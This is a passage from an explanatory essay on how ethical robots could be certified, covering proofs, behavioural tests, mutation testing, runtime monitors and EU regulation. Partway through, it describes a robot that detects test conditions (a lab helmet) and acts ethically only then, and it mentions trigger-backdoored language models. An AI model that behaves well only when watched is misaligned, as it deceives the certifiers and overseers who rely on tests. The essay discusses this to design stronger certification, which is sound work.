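The proofs don't cover the thresholds either. In most of their experiments, Bremner and colleagues counted the person as in danger when she was within 1.5 m of the dangerous object. If somebody changed this distance to 0, the robot would treat every task as equally safe for her and so ignore her safety. The checker would report no error, because it allows two tasks to be equally safe. They acknowledge that the robot's ethics depend on its thresholds as well as its rules, and they recommend developing a checker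 that works directly on Python code.

These two edits are the closest equivalents to the ones in the shell game, so model checking is weakest where it matters most for this kind of robot. A tester can easily fill this gap by giving the comparison function two distances, such as 0.2 m and 1 m, and checking which it ranks higher.

Other formal checks have similar gaps. Dyoub and Lisi describe how to search a set of ethical rules for four kinds of error: missing rules, contradictions, circular reasoning and redundancy. A set could pass all four checks even if someone replaced the recommended action in every rule with its opposite.

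Bremner and colleagues say that nobody can prove a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world. They say a proof about its decision code can only show that the robot acts for the right reasons, given the information it has.

### Testing the shell-game robots

A certifier would therefore need tests as well as proofs, and the shell game shows that test results depend heavily on what the tester records. The table adds an idle robot, which never acts, to the three robots that Vanderelst and Winfield built.

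| Robot | Player starts towards the correct button | Player starts towards the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Does nothing, player wins | Points to the correct button, player wins |
| Idle | Does nothing, player wins | Does nothing, player loses |
| Competitive | Walks to the correct button, player doesn't win | Walks to the correct button, player loses |
| Aggressive | Points to the wrong button, player loses | Does nothing, player loses |

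Suppose the tester records only whether the player wins. When the player starts towards the correct button, the result is the same with the ethical robot as with the idle one, so a manufacturer could pass this trial with a robot that was switched off. The results differ when the player starts towards the wrong button. But the player never wins with either the competitive or the aggressive robot, so the tester can't distinguish those two in any trial, however often they repeat it.

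Recording what the robot does solves this problem. When the player starts correctly, the competitive robot walks and the aggressive one points. The tester still needs both trials, because the aggressive robot behaves exactly like the idle one when the player is already heading for the wrong button. (Recording where the player ends up would also help, since the competitive robot leaves the player half a metre short of the correct button and the aggressive robot sends the player to the wrong one.)

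Bremner and colleagues gave their robot an "ethical black box", a recorder like those in aircraft, which logs the actions it considered, how each one scored, and why it chose one. If the log was accurate, the scores from a single trial would be enough to identify any of the four robots. For example, when the aggressive robot stood still, its log would show a negative score for doing so.

### Planting errors to test the tests

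Software engineers use mutation testing to find out whether a set of tests is good enough. They make many copies of a program, plant one small error in each, and run the tests on every copy. If the tests fail on a copy, they have caught the error, but if they pass, either the tests are too weak or the error makes no difference.

The method suits ethical robots well because the planted errors are the kind of edit that might make a robot compete with or harm people. The table applies it to the ethical shell-game robot, assuming the tester records the robot's actions.

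| Planted edit | Player starts correctly | Player starts wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's q replaces the player's q | Caught | Caught |
| Minus sign before the player's q | Caught | Caught |
| Difference needed for action raised from 0.2 to 1.2 | Missed | Caught |
| Distance in the formula for q raised from 0.25 to 0.35 | Missed | Missed |

Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 1.2 produces the idle robot. Every q is between 0 and 1, so the highest and lowest can't differ by more than 1, and the Ethical Layer never acts. Tests that only start the player towards the correct button would miss this edit, so planting it as a deliberate error would show that they need another trial.

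Neither trial detects the change from 0.25 to 0.35. The change moves the curve for q slightly but leaves the outcomes in the same order, so the robot makes the same choice. Engineers call a harmless edit like this an equivalent mutant. Someone has to decide whether each edit the tests miss is harmless, which can take a lot of work for a large program.

### Behaviour that is switched off during tests

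Mutation testing measures how well the tests check the behaviour they trigger. It can't show how a robot will behave outside testing. Volkswagen's emissions software, for example, recognised a test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose it by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

For the shell-game assistant, the clue could be the helmet the player wears in the laboratory. The assistant could run the ethical version of its scoring line when it detected a helmet and the aggressive version when it didn't. It would pass both trials, and those trials would catch every serious error a tester planted in the ethical version.

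Mutation testing might still provide a clue if the certifier had the complete source code. No test would catch an error planted in the aggressive version, because the tests would never run that line, and the certifier could then ask what the line was for. This wouldn't work if the manufacturer handed over a clean copy of the code and sold robots running different code. It also wouldn't help with a language model trained to misbehave only when a certain trigger appears, because the model has no such line to find.

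Certifiers can make such cheating harder by copying what the researchers did with the cars. They could buy robots from ordinary shops and test them without warning in real homes, with different people and without laboratory equipment. They could also build the program from the source code and compare it with the software on those robots.

### The robot in use

The same comparison can show whether the robot in the hospital runs the version the certifier examined, and digital signatures can automate it. The comparison has to include everything that affects the robot's choices, such as thresholds, user settings, the simulator and any learned model. Otherwise someone could change the danger threshold to 0 on a certified robot without the comparison detecting it.

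To catch problems that appear only in use, engineers can add a runtime monitor, a small program that watches a system and raises an alarm if the system breaks a stated requirement. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robot arm for grasping space debris, for which engineers wrote 20 requirements. Runtime monitors could detect faults that the engineers deliberately introduced. The experiments also showed that requirements that seemed to hold in simulation could run into the limits of the physical hardware.

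A monitor for the shell-game assistant could raise an alarm whenever the robot pointed to a button other than the one it had been told was correct. This would catch the aggressive robot the first time it misled a player, but it would never catch the competitive robot, which doesn't point at anything. The certifier would therefore need another requirement, such as never blocking a player who is heading for the correct button. Bremner and colleagues propose that monitors also check the assumptions behind a proof, so that the robot can react if it enters a situation the proof doesn't cover.

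### Standards and laws in late 2026

One of the ethical standards Vanderelst and Winfield had in mind was BS 8611, a British guide first published in 2016 and revised in 2023. It gives designers recommendations for finding ethical hazards, such as deception and misplaced trust, and reducing the risks. It sets no requirements, so a certifier has no fixed list against which to pass or fail a robot.

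IEEE 7001, a standard from an international engineering association, sets levels of transparency that an assessor can test. Transparency here means how well a system lets people find out what it did and why. The standard has separate scales for different groups, including users and accident investigators. Transparency helps people discover bad behaviour but doesn't rule it out. An aggressive robot could score well on these scales if it truthfully explained that it had pointed to the wrong button to make the player lose.

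The European Union's Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 is binding law and will apply from 20 January 2027. It covers many robots, and its section on protection against corruption deals with the kind of tampering that worried Vanderelst and Winfield. Manufacturers must identify the software and data that a machine needs to meet the safety requirements, and protect both against accidental and deliberate corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running and must collect evidence of any changes to it.

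These duties apply when safety is at stake. The regulation protects the software that an intruder would have to corrupt to make a robot arm ignore nearby people. It probably doesn't cover the line of code that makes an assistant point to the wrong button, because nobody gets hurt. It does extend slightly beyond injury, since designers must also consider the psychological stress of working with a machine.

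The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies more widely, to products that contain software and can connect to other devices or networks. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Products must protect their programs, commands and settings against changes that the user hasn't authorised, but these safeguards would protect a harmful objective that the manufacturer installed equally well. Neither this law nor the Machinery Regulation generally covers driverless cars, which have their own approval rules.

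The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating how a robot treats people. It requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, keep logs and allow human oversight. According to the *National Law Review*, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, as robots usually are. The earlier one applies to AI used in certain sensitive areas, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. A robot doesn't count as high-risk merely because it contains AI, so these duties may not apply to many robot assistants.

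Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned AI that uses deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might cover an assistant that tricked people out of their savings, though probably not one that made them lose a game. It lets the authorities act against a harmful product, but it doesn't certify that any other product is ethical.

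None of these standards and laws certifies ethical behaviour. BS 8611 guides the design process, IEEE 7001 assesses transparency, the Machinery Regulation covers safety, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers security. The AI Act covers safety and rights, and sets requirements for how developers work. The competitive shell-game robot could probably satisfy all of them, since it is physically safe, can be secure, and doesn't deceive anyone. Even for safety, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists finding adequate evidence for certification as a remaining challenge.

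### Which changes should require re-approval?

Under EU law, an edit of any length can mean that a product needs a new assessment. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change made after sale is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer hadn't planned it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs certain further protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. The test under the Cyber Resilience Act is whether a change affects compliance with the Act's security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. The AI Act has a similar test for high-risk systems, but it exempts changes the developer planned for in the first assessment.

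These definitions are sensible for safety and security, but they could miss a change in ethics. Adding the minus sign to the shell-game assistant creates no physical hazard, doesn't weaken its security, and doesn't change its official purpose of advising a player.

A certificate for ethics would need its own list of changes, such as this one:

| Change | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Any sign, weight, threshold or ranking in the objective or rules | Re-approve the rules and repeat all behavioural tests |
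| The way the robot lists or selects actions | Repeat the proofs and all behavioural tests |
| The simulator or the model of the person | Repeat all behavioural tests |
| Further training of a learned model | Repeat all behavioural tests, including on unrelated tasks |
| New users, tasks or surroundings | Review the rules and add tests |
| A security repair elsewhere in the program | Compare decisions before and after automatically |
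| A rewrite meant to leave behaviour the same | Compare decisions before and after automatically |

Further training calls for broad tests because narrow training on bad examples can make a language model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Certification should also cover changes to the simulator, because the robot acts on the simulator's forecasts. If an update made the simulator wrongly predict that people ignore pointing, the shell-game assistant would stop pointing and try to block the player instead, even though its objective hadn't changed.

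The number of lines changed would be a poor guide to whether an edit affects a robot's behavior. A one-character edit, a minus sign, was enough to make the warehouse robot take the person's parts, whereas translating its whole program into another programming language would change every line and might not change any of its decisions. A rule that exempted short edits from review would allow the first change and delay the second. Manufacturers could also easily evade the rule by splitting a long change into several short ones.

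Comparing decisions is a better method. The certifier could keep a large set of situations, run the old and new versions on all of them, and look at every case where the choice differs. The set should include situations where the usual best action isn't available, such as an aisle too narrow for the warehouse robot to share. If the objective is written as a formula, the 2ε bound can show that the choice can't have changed in some situations, so the certifier can skip testing those. The certifier has to rely on tests for a learned model.

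If every update needed full approval, manufacturers might delay urgent security repairs, leaving robots open to the attacks that certification is supposed to guard against. So a repair that changes no decision in the comparison could go out at once and be reviewed afterwards. The manufacturer shouldn't decide alone which updates qualify, since a dishonest one could describe a new objective as a repair. The certifier doesn't have to trust that description if it receives every new version and runs the comparison itself.
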